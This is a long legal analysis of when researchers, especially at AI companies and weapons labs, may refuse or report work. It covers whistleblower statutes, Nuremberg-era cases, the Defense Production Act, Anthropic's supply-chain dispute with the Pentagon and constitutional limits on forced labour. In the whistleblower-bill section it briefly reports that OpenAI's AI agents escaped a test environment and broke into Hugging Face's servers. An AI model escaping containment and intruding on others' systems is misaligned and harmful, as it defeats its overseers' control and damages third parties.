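Most people at Los Alamos work for a contractor, so the federal employee's right to disobey does not cover them. The Energy Department has a separate rule, Part 708, for contractor staff at its sites. Under *Protected conduct* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a contractor may not retaliate against an employee who refuses to take part in an activity she believes would violate a federal health or safety law. The rule also protects an employee who refuses because she reasonably fears serious injury to herself, other employees or the public.

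The Code of Federal Regulations' *Filing a complaint based on retaliation for refusal to participate* allows a researcher to file a complaint only if, before refusing, she asked her employer to correct the violation or remove the danger and the employer declined. Within 30 days of refusing, she must also report the problem and her reasons to her employer, a higher contractor, the Energy Department, a member of Congress or another official who oversees the site.

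If the contractor retaliates, she has 90 days to file a complaint. She must show that her refusal contributed to the retaliation, and the contractor must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way anyway. The department can order reinstatement and back pay.

The rule protects reporting much more widely than refusing. An employee may report any substantial violation of law, as well as fraud, gross waste or abuse of authority, but may refuse work only over health and safety. A physicist who learns that her project breaks procurement rules can therefore tell Congress, but she has to keep working on it.

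A warhead designer who argued that her work threatens serious injury to the public would almost certainly fail, although the words of the rule arguably cover her claim. Under the rule, the employee is expected to ask for the danger to be removed, which makes sense for a leaking glovebox but not for a bomb that Congress has funded. An AI researcher told to connect an untested model to the controls of a reactor or chemical plant at the site would have a much better case.

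General workplace safety law makes the same distinction between a hazardous workplace and a hazardous product. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), two maintenance workers at an appliance factory refused to walk on a mesh screen high above the floor, less than two weeks after a colleague had fallen through it to his death. The Supreme Court upheld a regulation that protects such refusals when a worker reasonably fears death or serious injury and has no time to call an inspector. The regulation does not protect an engineer who refuses work because she fears for the people her product will be used against.

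### State laws that cover refusal

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers staff at every leading AI company in the state and matters more to most AI researchers than any law written for AI. It forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee for refusing to take part in an activity that would violate a state or federal statute, rule or regulation. But in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a state appeals court held that an employee who refuses must show that the activity would have broken the law. An employee who reports a violation needs only a reasonable belief that the law was broken.

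New York's statute, which the state widened in 2022, gives more protection. It covers an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that she reasonably believes is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) names New York as the exception among state laws, most of which protect only reports of legal violations.

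An engineer in New York might therefore have a claim if she refused to work on a targeting model because it mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones. She would have to persuade a court that people in a foreign war zone count as "the public", and that a model still in testing already poses a specific danger. No court appears to have decided either point.

### Weapons work that is itself a crime

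A researcher is safest refusing a task that is itself a crime. Under federal law, knowingly developing, producing or possessing a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon is punishable by up to life in prison. A similar statute covers chemical weapons. A government official's request does not make developing such a weapon lawful under either statute. Both allow protective work, such as developing vaccines and detectors, so an experiment that is a crime in one programme can be lawful in another. Training a model to design a nerve agent for battlefield use would probably be a crime, but testing whether a model helps users design one, in order to block that help, would not.

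The Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to take part in developing atomic weapons without authorisation, but it authorises the Energy Department to develop them. A calculation that is lawful at Los Alamos could therefore be a felony in a private workshop.

Some countries have banned more weapons than the United States has. In 2010 Britain made it a crime to develop or produce cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. An engineer in Bristol could therefore refuse to design one because the work is unlawful, but an engineer in Texas could not refuse on that ground.

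Most military AI work falls outside such bans. No American statute or treaty in force prohibits autonomous weapons as such, or the use of AI to select targets. War crimes law applies to how an armed force uses a system, and a system that can be used lawfully is generally lawful to build. Criminal law comes closer to prohibiting some surveillance work. Federal law punishes officials who intentionally conduct electronic surveillance without legal authority, and an engineer who knowingly built a tool for that purpose might be an accomplice. But Google's contract with the Pentagon covers "any lawful government purpose", so an engineer who refused to work under it would have to identify a particular unlawful use. The people who know about such uses work on classified networks she may never see.

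### The argument from Nuremberg

After the Second World War, Allied courts rejected the defence that a person had only followed orders. Objectors have often concluded from this that if the law can punish someone for obeying, it must give that person a right to refuse. The Zyklon B case is the most relevant precedent for civilians who supply technology.

Bruno Tesch owned a Hamburg firm that sold Zyklon B, a pesticide based on prussic acid, and trained people to use it. In March 1946 a British military court tried him, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and the firm's senior gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn. Prosecutors charged them with supplying the gas knowing that the SS used it to murder people in concentration camps. The defendants said they had believed it was for killing vermin. A former bookkeeper testified that he had read a travel report in which Tesch described advising the German military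 to kill Jews with the gas. The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, and both were hanged.

The court acquitted Drosihn. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, told its members to ask whether Drosihn had been in a position to influence or prevent the supply of gas to Auschwitz. If he had not, his knowledge could not make him guilty. An ordinary engineer at an AI company resembles Drosihn far more than Tesch, since she seldom chooses the customers. But she may have more influence over the product, and a modern court might not acquit a specialist who knowingly adapted a system for murder.

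Other prosecutions have depended on what the defendants knew. In 1948 an American tribunal acquitted executives of the chemical company IG Farben of responsibility for Zyklon B because the evidence did not show that they knew how the SS used it. The tribunal convicted several of them of other crimes. Dutch courts later convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's government a chemical that it turned into mustard gas. Van Anraat and Tesch each ran the business involved and chose the customer.

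American courts have been unreceptive to the Nuremberg argument as a reason to refuse. David Mitchell used it to resist the draft, but a federal appeals court answered in 1966 that the power to raise an army is separate from the use the President makes of it, and Mitchell went to prison. A court could similarly tell an engineer that her employer may assign her to build a system, whatever somebody later does with it.

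The argument also adds little to existing law for employees. An engineer who knows that she is helping to commit a war crime can already refuse in most states, because the work is criminal. If the work looks lawful, she is not criminally liable, and the precedents give her no right to stop. The hard case is when she has good reason to suspect a crime but cannot confirm it. Her uncertainty will probably protect her from prosecution, but it may also leave her unable to prove that her refusal was justified.

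### Who may report what, and to whom

Such an engineer may still be able to report what she suspects, because most reporting laws require only a reasonable belief. The table lists three laws in force and one bill.

| Law | Who may report | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 4701 (United States) | Employees of defence contractors, subcontractors and grantees | Gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or illegality connected with a defence contract; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Congress, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, responsible Pentagon and Justice Department officials, courts, and company managers who investigate misconduct |
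| SB 53 (California) | Employees of developers of the most advanced models whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk; violations of the Act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, their own managers and colleagues with power to investigate |
| AI Act and Whistleblower Directive (European Union) | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company's internal channel and public authorities; the public in limited circumstances |
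| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (American bill) | Employees and independent contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and security weaknesses that could let someone steal the technology | Regulators, the US Attorney General, Congress and the employer |

All four protect disclosure, and none expressly protects refusal. Under section 4701, a contractor may not dismiss an engineer for telling the Pentagon's inspector general that it hid a targeting model's error rate. If she then stops working on the model, the section does not cover that decision. She may do better under the False Claims Act, which deals with fraud on the government and protects "efforts to stop" it. Some courts have counted refusing to join the fraud as such an effort. Section 4701 does not list journalists or outside safety groups among those who may receive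 a report, and it largely excludes disclosures about the activities of intelligence agencies. (Classified information has its own rules.)

California's AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who the law's whistleblower protections cover. An engineer whose job is to improve a model's performance may not be covered if she notices a danger outside that job. The risk must also be catastrophic, which the Act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

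The Act does not count "lawful activity of the federal government" as a catastrophic risk, an exclusion that matters even more for military work. A researcher could use the Act to report that her company's model might help terrorists make a pathogen, but not that the Pentagon will use the model in lawful operations that kill many people.

EU law has a similar limit. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, but the Act does not apply to systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An employee in Paris can report that a general-purpose model breaches the Act, even if an army is among its customers. A report about a purpose-built targeting system would need another legal basis.

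The American bill would protect more kinds of safety report. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. It would forbid retaliation against a person for "providing information", and Sayidali and colleagues point out that this information could concern a danger that breaks no law. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues argue that an employee who had warned the government about this beforehand could not have been sure of protection under current law. SB 53's threshold would probably have excluded such a warning unless the employee could reasonably have expected far greater damage.

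Grassley's bill has not become law. PolicySoup's bill-tracker entry, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed it in committee in mid-2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 15 October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House-passed version of the defence bill with a Senate committee's version. Even if the amendment became law, it would leave gaps. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants it to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent, and to forbid confidentiality agreements that discourage reporting.

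### Speech by public employees

Researchers who work for the government can also rely on the First Amendment, although it protects them least when they speak as part of their jobs. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), an Illinois school dismissed a teacher for criticising its finances in a letter to a newspaper. The Supreme Court ruled for the teacher and held that when public employees speak as citizens on a matter of public concern, courts must weigh their interest in speaking against the employer's interest in running an efficient service.

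*Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) greatly reduced that protection. Richard Ceballos, a Los Angeles prosecutor, wrote a memo warning that police had used a seriously misleading statement to obtain a search warrant. He claimed his superiors punished him for it. The Supreme Court ruled against him 5–4 because he had written the memo as part of his official duties.

A safety evaluator at a government AI laboratory would be in the same position as Ceballos. If she writes an internal report that a model is unsafe, the First Amendment does not protect the report, because writing it is part of her job. A newspaper article on the same subject might be protected, but it could violate secrecy rules. The Supreme Court left open whether the rule applies to scholarship and teaching, and several appeals courts have since held that it does not, so a professor at a state university has more freedom to publish.

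Courts disagree about whether refusing to speak falsely counts as protected speech. In 2011, the federal appeals court in New York protected a police officer who refused to replace a truthful report about a colleague's violence with a false one. The same year, the appeals court in Washington rejected that approach in a case about an official who refused to sign a statement his agency had drafted. A federal evaluator whose manager told her to certify a false test result would do better to rely on section 2302(b)(9)(D), since knowingly making a false official statement is usually a crime.

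### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute concerned how safety researchers may communicate with people outside the company, a matter the reporting laws mostly leave to the employer. It did not concern military work, and none of the three had refused an assignment.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told reporters that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers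 and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026) says that OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

The researchers deny giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. They set out their own accounts in a letter to its safety oversight bodies, published as Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*:

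- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face incident. He says that policies were changing during the investigation and that he tried to follow them. He was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR.
- Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring. He says that he consulted his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing documents and believed that senior staff supported the work.
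- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove the access, that it failed to do so, and that she reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.

All three deny being the source of a press leak about new model designs. Their letter gives specific explanations that OpenAI could rebut, but it does not address the disappearing messages. OpenAI has given few details, so outsiders cannot tell whether it enforced a clear policy or used one as a pretext. On 29 October twenty House Democrats asked the company what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. Constantin reports that the Democrats wanted answers by 13 November.

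As safety staff, the three probably belonged to the group that SB 53 protects. But the Act protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and METR and Redwood, as private organisations, are not on that list. California's general statute has a similar list. Any warnings the three gave their managers about a catastrophic risk could be protected, in which case OpenAI could not lawfully dismiss them for giving those warnings. In their letter, they mostly defend their contacts with outsiders as part of their work, and they would have to rely on the permission they say they had for those contacts.

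## Emergency production orders to companies

Managers at Google and OpenAI chose the contracts and policies that their employees objected to. Under the Defense Production Act, the American government can also order a company to do defence work that its managers would rather decline. Such an order does not oblige individual employees to stay and do the work, but it gives their employer a much stronger reason to insist that those who stay do it.

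### What Title I allows

Section 4511(a), the main provision of the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, lets the President put defence contracts ahead of other business, make companies accept them, and allocate materials, services and facilities.

The government uses the first power routinely. The Pentagon puts a priority rating on a contract, and the supplier must fill that contract before any unrated one. If an AI company has promised a bank computing time that the Pentagon now needs, the bank has to wait, and the Act shields the company from paying damages for the delay. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes this authority as well established and notes that it already covers software.

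The other two powers go further. The President can require any company he finds capable of performing a contract to accept it, and he can allocate goods and services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate. During the Korean War the government used allocation to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. But Rozenshtein, citing the former military appeals judge James Baker, reports that it has barely used the power since, so courts have had little occasion to decide how far it extends.

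The government may not use Title I to make a private person help produce chemical or biological warfare capabilities unless the President, or a cabinet-level official he designates, authorises it. Even then, the criminal bans on those weapons would apply. Title I contains no similar limit for nuclear or autonomous weapons.

### Rejecting an order

Under section 700.13 of the Commerce Department's regulations, a company must reject a rated order that it cannot fill by the requested date, and tell the buyer the earliest date it can manage. It may also reject an order if the buyer will not meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the company does not supply the item or perform the service. It ordinarily has ten or fifteen working days to answer, depending on the rating. The regulations do not list moral objection as a ground for rejection, and the department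 can direct a company to accept an order it could otherwise reject.

An AI company might argue that its usage policy is one of its established terms. The regulations forbid suppliers to give rated orders worse terms than comparable unrated ones, but they do not entitle the Pentagon to better terms than other customers. This is a good argument for a company that bans autonomous weapons for all its customers, but it would help little if the Commerce Department directed the company to accept the order.

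Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. The fine is trivial for a leading AI company, though the prison term would presumably worry its executives. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, and a company that defied the court would risk much larger fines for contempt. For these reasons, Rozenshtein expected a company to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order.

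### "Other than contracts of employment"

The priority and acceptance powers cover contracts and orders "other than contracts of employment". The President can therefore put a laboratory's contract with the army ahead of its contract with a retailer, but cannot use the same power to make an engineer accept a job at the laboratory or put it ahead of her current job.

The exclusion for employment contracts appears only in the first half of section 4511(a). The second half, on allocation, has covered services as well as materials and facilities since 1991. A government lawyer might therefore argue that a team of researchers provides a "service" which the President can allocate to a military project. This argument is very unlikely to succeed, because it would let the government do by allocation what the first half forbids. Courts would also expect much clearer wording before reading a labour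 draft into a law about production, particularly given the constitutional ban on involuntary servitude. On the more natural reading, the government can allocate the service that a company sells, and the company has to find the staff.

Freelancers have less protection. The Act defines "person" to include individuals, and a self-employed engineer who audits AI models sells her services under contracts that are not employment contracts. Read literally, the Act could allow the President to order her to accept a contract. No published case appears to involve such an order. Her main defence would be the constitutional limits on forced work.

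A company under a production order can still assign an ordinary employee to the rated work and dismiss her if she refuses. Title VII still applies to a religious or moral objection, but if she is hard to replace, the order may help the company prove that accommodating her would cause undue hardship, because the company could face prosecution for missing a delivery date.

She can also resign. The company accepted the order and she did not, so leaving is not a refusal to perform it.

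An engineer would take a greater risk by staying and obstructing the work than by resigning. A court order against a company also binds employees who know about it, so an engineer who deliberately slowed the project could be in contempt. The Commerce Department's rules also forbid anyone to solicit or influence another person not to do something the Act requires. A prosecutor might use this rule against an engineer who organised a mass resignation, but the case would be weak, because the Act does not require her colleagues to stay. An executive who encouraged them to leave so that the company could not deliver would face a much greater legal risk.

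### If the people able to do the work leave

Suppose sixty people at a company know how to retrain its main model. The government orders a military version within ninety days, and fifty of them resign in the first week. The company must promptly tell the government that the work will be late and why. Since the Act punishes only wilful failure, the company would have a good defence if it had offered bonuses, advertised the vacancies and moved other staff onto the project. That defence would be less credible if its chief executive had publicly applauded the resignations.

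After a mass resignation, the government could place the order with a rival, try to hire the people who had left, or demand what the company already has. A handful of people can hand over a finished model or a block of computing capacity, so a mass resignation would do far more to stop new research than to keep an existing system from the Pentagon.

Apple's dispute with the FBI came close to testing this in 2016. The FBI wanted the company to write software to help unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple estimated the job would take six to ten employees between two and four weeks, and some of its engineers told reporters they might quit rather than do it. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped its request, so no judge had to decide what Apple's obligations would be if the engineers left.

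The government can stop a strike more easily than a series of resignations. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, the President can ask a court to suspend a strike for up to eighty days if the strike affects a substantial part of an industry and endangers national health or safety. A strike at one laboratory might not be large enough to qualify. The same Act provides that an individual who quits does nothing illegal, and that no court may order her back to work without her consent.

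### Seizing the company

If the government tried to take over a company that refused, it could no longer use the Defense Production Act to do so. Only three of the act's seven original titles remain in effect (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026), and its power to requisition property lapsed in 1953.

In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills, without relying on a statute. The companies' presidents stayed on to run the mills for the government. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman. Justice Black reasoned that Truman had in effect made a law, which only Congress can do. Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle strikes when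 it wrote the Taft-Hartley Act. Two other statutes did let the government take property, but its lawyers admitted that it had not met their conditions. The government returned the mills to their owners, and the workers struck for more than seven weeks.

One of those two statutes is still in force as section 3816 of Title 50. It lets the government order articles or materials for the armed forces from any plant, mine or other facility able to produce them. If the owner refuses, delivers late or demands an unreasonable price, the President may take possession of the facility and have a government agency run it, with fair compensation to the owner. Wilful refusal carries up to three years in prison, compared with up to one year under the Defense Production Act.

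This section fits a factory making artillery shells much better than an AI company, because it covers articles and materials, and access to a model over a network looks more like a service. A copy of the model for the Pentagon's own servers would be closer to an article, and a data centre might count as a facility, but no court appears to have decided either point.

Seizure would give the government the buildings and computers but would not oblige anyone to keep working in them. Section 3816 preserves employees' rights under existing labour and safety laws and does not stop them from resigning, but they might lose much of their freedom to strike. Truman seized the country's soft-coal mines in 1946 under a wartime statute, and the miners stopped work that autumn. In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the Supreme Court held that the law that normally keeps federal courts from forbidding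 strikes did not apply, because the government was now the miners' employer. It upheld heavy fines on the union. Researchers at a seized laboratory who planned a joint stoppage would face the same argument.

### The threat to use the Act against Anthropic

Anthropic makes the Claude models, which American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers, but they prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model.

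In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for new terms allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, instructed his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts.

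Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the two limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to the armed forces and the second that they cannot do without it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, and the government chose to exclude the company.

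### Whether a retrained model is a new product

No court therefore ruled on the threatened order. Rozenshtein, writing the day after the meeting, thought a ruling would depend on which of two things the government demanded.

An order might have demanded the existing model without the contractual limits. The government could argue that a model with the same weights (the numbers that training produces) is the same product on different terms, and that the allocation power expressly covers conditions. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions are part of the service and that it sells Claude to nobody without them. Rozenshtein thought both arguments were respectable, but that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government. Such an order would probably have given Anthropic's researchers no task to refuse, because the company would have complied by deleting two clauses from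 a contract.

The government might instead have ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer refused certain requests. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the regulations ordinarily let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. Federal emergency agencies have said they can make companies accept contracts for unfamiliar products. Baker replied that Congress should have stated such a large power clearly but did not. Courts have also become more sceptical of agencies that find sweeping authority in ambiguous statutes.

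The government could have replied that the Act's definition of services includes the development of a critical technology item, which could describe training a model. It could also have pointed out that Anthropic had supplied "Claude Gov", a set of models made for national security users, since March 2025. That would have made it harder for Anthropic to claim that it does not perform this service. Anthropic could still have argued that making a model more useful to intelligence analysts is a different service from removing safeguards it considers essential. That is probably the better argument, but it becomes weaker with every safeguard the company agrees to relax.

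Rozenshtein also raised a constitutional objection. If choices about training are expression, an order to retrain might compel a company to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court has accepted that some decisions by online platforms about which content to show are protected speech, but several justices doubted how far this extends to algorithms. Any such right would belong to the company, so if Anthropic had lost or given in, its researchers would have had to retrain the model, accept other work or leave.

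### The supply-chain designations

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. On 3 March he made a formal determination under two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets him exclude suppliers from sensitive military information systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets agency heads exclude risky suppliers of information technology more generally.

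Neither statute compels anyone to work, but exclusion can be a severe penalty for declining. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. The Pentagon had not entirely given up on a contract. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memorandum justified the designation, emailed Amodei that they were "very close".

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 Act to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. A California judge suspended the government's measures on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 Act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit's judges were reluctant to manage the Pentagon's access to AI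 during an active military conflict.

### Why the two courts reached opposite results

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin thought these words described covert attacks, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government no longer relied on its early claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use. It still feared that the company might secretly corrupt a future version, but the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to deploy it.

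The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on 25 September, by two votes to one. The definition in the 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" or disrupt its function. Judges Katsas and Rao took "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to grant it, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Under this reading, bad motives were unnecessary. It was enough that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that some of them had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, as noted in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic could train each new version differently, and thought the Pentagon could not be expected to use an old one forever.

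Judge Henderson dissented. She interpreted "manipulate" in light of the nearby terms "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it requires deliberate subversion by deceptive means. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports her warning that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

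The wording gives the majority some support, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older statute has "an adversary", and "manipulate" where it has "subvert". But it is hard to see a limit to the majority's reading. A supplier that caps the number of users or disables a feature it considers unsafe also controls its product so as to deny a function. The remaining safeguard is that the Secretary must find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are unavailable. The majority reviewed that finding deferentially, accepting that he could prefer a complete break to examining each use of Claude.

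The difference between the statutes explains much of the conflict between the rulings, and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. But the two courts also disagreed about the Constitution. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael had written in a memorandum that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and the Pentagon had accepted the same two limits for two years while praising the product. The D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

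The ultimatum of 24 February supports the D.C. Circuit's explanation, because Hegseth said in advance that refusing the term would lead to exclusion. Lin's explanation better fits the ban on all dealings between Anthropic and military contractors, which the government later conceded had no legal basis. Only Lin's case covered that ban, so each court may have been partly right about the actions it judged.

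Lin and the D.C. Circuit also disagreed about notice. Lin held that the government had to hear Anthropic before excluding it, because the situation was not urgent. The D.C. Circuit held that the need to act quickly justified a hearing afterwards. Anthropic responded to the Pentagon's evidence later in the spring, and on 3 June Hegseth refused to reconsider.

Most outside commentators have sided with the party they already supported. CCIA, a technology trade association, had joined a brief for Anthropic. Joel Thayer, who filed one for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when its supplier keeps control over lawful uses. This is the government's strongest practical argument, but the Pentagon could have avoided that uncertainty by buying from another supplier, as Lin stressed it was free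 to do.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case with all its judges. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's objection that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, with the request still undecided, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive. That record is encouraging for Anthropic, but three cases are a small sample. The exclusion under the 2018 Act remains in force in the meantime.

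The D.C. Circuit's reasoning would probably not apply to a company that merely let its staff opt out of military projects, because such a policy affects who does the work, not what the product does. But a company whose researchers train a model to refuse certain military tasks is doing what the majority called manipulation, even if it does so openly.

### The Act's expiry and H.R. 7688

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times. The deadline was 30 September 2026. *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a Senate Appropriations Committee draft dated 2 August for that autumn's stopgap funding law, would move the deadline to 11 December 2026 (section 2004). If the final law kept that date, Title I will lapse then unless Congress extends it again.

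The Act lapsed for a time in October and November 2025. Another lapse would remove the main basis for an order to an AI company. The government could still use section 3816, which has no expiry date, but it would have to show that it was ordering an article or material.

A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act until 30 September 2031 and narrow it. The President can now use Title I whenever he thinks it necessary or appropriate for national defence. Under the bill, he could use the priority powers only to address a national emergency he has declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill by 41 to 0 in April 2026, but the Senate had no companion bill by 13 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

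If the bill had been law in February 2026, Hegseth would have had to connect his demand to a declared emergency, and a contract dispute with one supplier is not obviously an emergency. But presidents declare national emergencies easily and often, and a president who wanted control of a model could declare one about AI. The bill's changes to Title I, as the Congressional Research Service describes them, would also leave open whether a company must make a product it does not already sell.

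## Constitutional and treaty limits on forced work

A production order leaves a company's engineers free to resign. If too many left, a government might try to make quitting a crime or order particular people to work in a laboratory. In the United States, either measure would have to comply with the Thirteenth Amendment, which since 1865 has banned slavery and "involuntary servitude" except as punishment for a crime. Most countries have also promised by treaty not to use forced labour, though the treaties make exceptions for military service and emergencies.

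### The right to quit

Alonzo Bailey, a Black farm worker in Alabama, agreed in December 1907 to work for the Riverside Company for a year at $12 a month, and took a $15 advance. He left after about five weeks without repaying it. Alabama law punished workers who took an advance intending to defraud their employer, and treated leaving without repaying as evidence of that intention. The state's courts did not let defendants testify about their unstated intentions. Bailey received a $30 fine plus costs, or 136 days of hard labour if he did not pay.

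In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Alabama's presumption of fraud because in practice it let the state imprison people for breaking a work contract. Bailey owed his employer compensation for any loss, but the state could not use the criminal law to make him work.

Florida kept a similar presumption in its statutes after the courts had rejected it. In *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of an illiterate labourer who had pleaded guilty over a $5 advance and been fined $100. Justice Robert Jackson explained that a worker's main defence against bad pay or harsh treatment is "the right to change employers", because an employer whose workers can't leave has little reason to treat them better. He concluded that no state can "make the quitting of work any component of a crime".

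The same reasoning protects a researcher who leaves early after taking a seven-figure signing bonus. Her company may be able to sue to recover the bonus, but the state cannot jail her for leaving. However, both cases concerned debts to private employers, and Jackson accepted that forced labour could be lawful in "some special circumstances".

The right to quit is also an individual right. In 1949 the Supreme Court held that courts may order strikers back to work without imposing involuntary servitude, because each striker can still resign (Annenberg Classroom, *Striking Workers Can Be Made To Return To Work*). A court could therefore stop a "research strike" without violating the Thirteenth Amendment, provided that a statute allowed the order and each researcher remained free to quit.

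### What counts as coercion

People often stay in jobs they want to leave because quitting would be very expensive. In *United States v. Kozminski* (1988), the Supreme Court distinguished that sort of pressure from servitude. Two men with intellectual disabilities worked on a Michigan dairy farm seven days a week, often for 17 hours a day, and eventually for no pay. The farmers abused them, isolated them and brought them back when they left. Prosecutors argued that the men were "psychological hostages".

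The Supreme Court held that, for criminal prosecutions, involuntary servitude requires the use or threat of physical restraint, physical injury or legal coercion, so psychological pressure alone is not enough. The Court ordered a new trial because the jury instructions had allowed a conviction without physical or legal coercion.

An AI company that warns a researcher she will lose unvested shares if she resigns does not hold her in servitude under this test. Threatening a foreign researcher with deportation is legally riskier, because the Court noted that such a threat to an immigrant might count as legal coercion. Telling her only that her visa depends on her job probably would not count.

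Congress widened the criminal law in 2000 by adding a separate offence of forced labour, which covers threats of serious financial harm and abuse of the legal process. The Court had also left open how far the Thirteenth Amendment itself reaches. Neither point matters much to a labour draft, because a law that threatened researchers with prison for refusing a job would plainly use legal coercion. Defenders of the draft would have to argue that the Constitution allows this coercion.

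### Military service and road work

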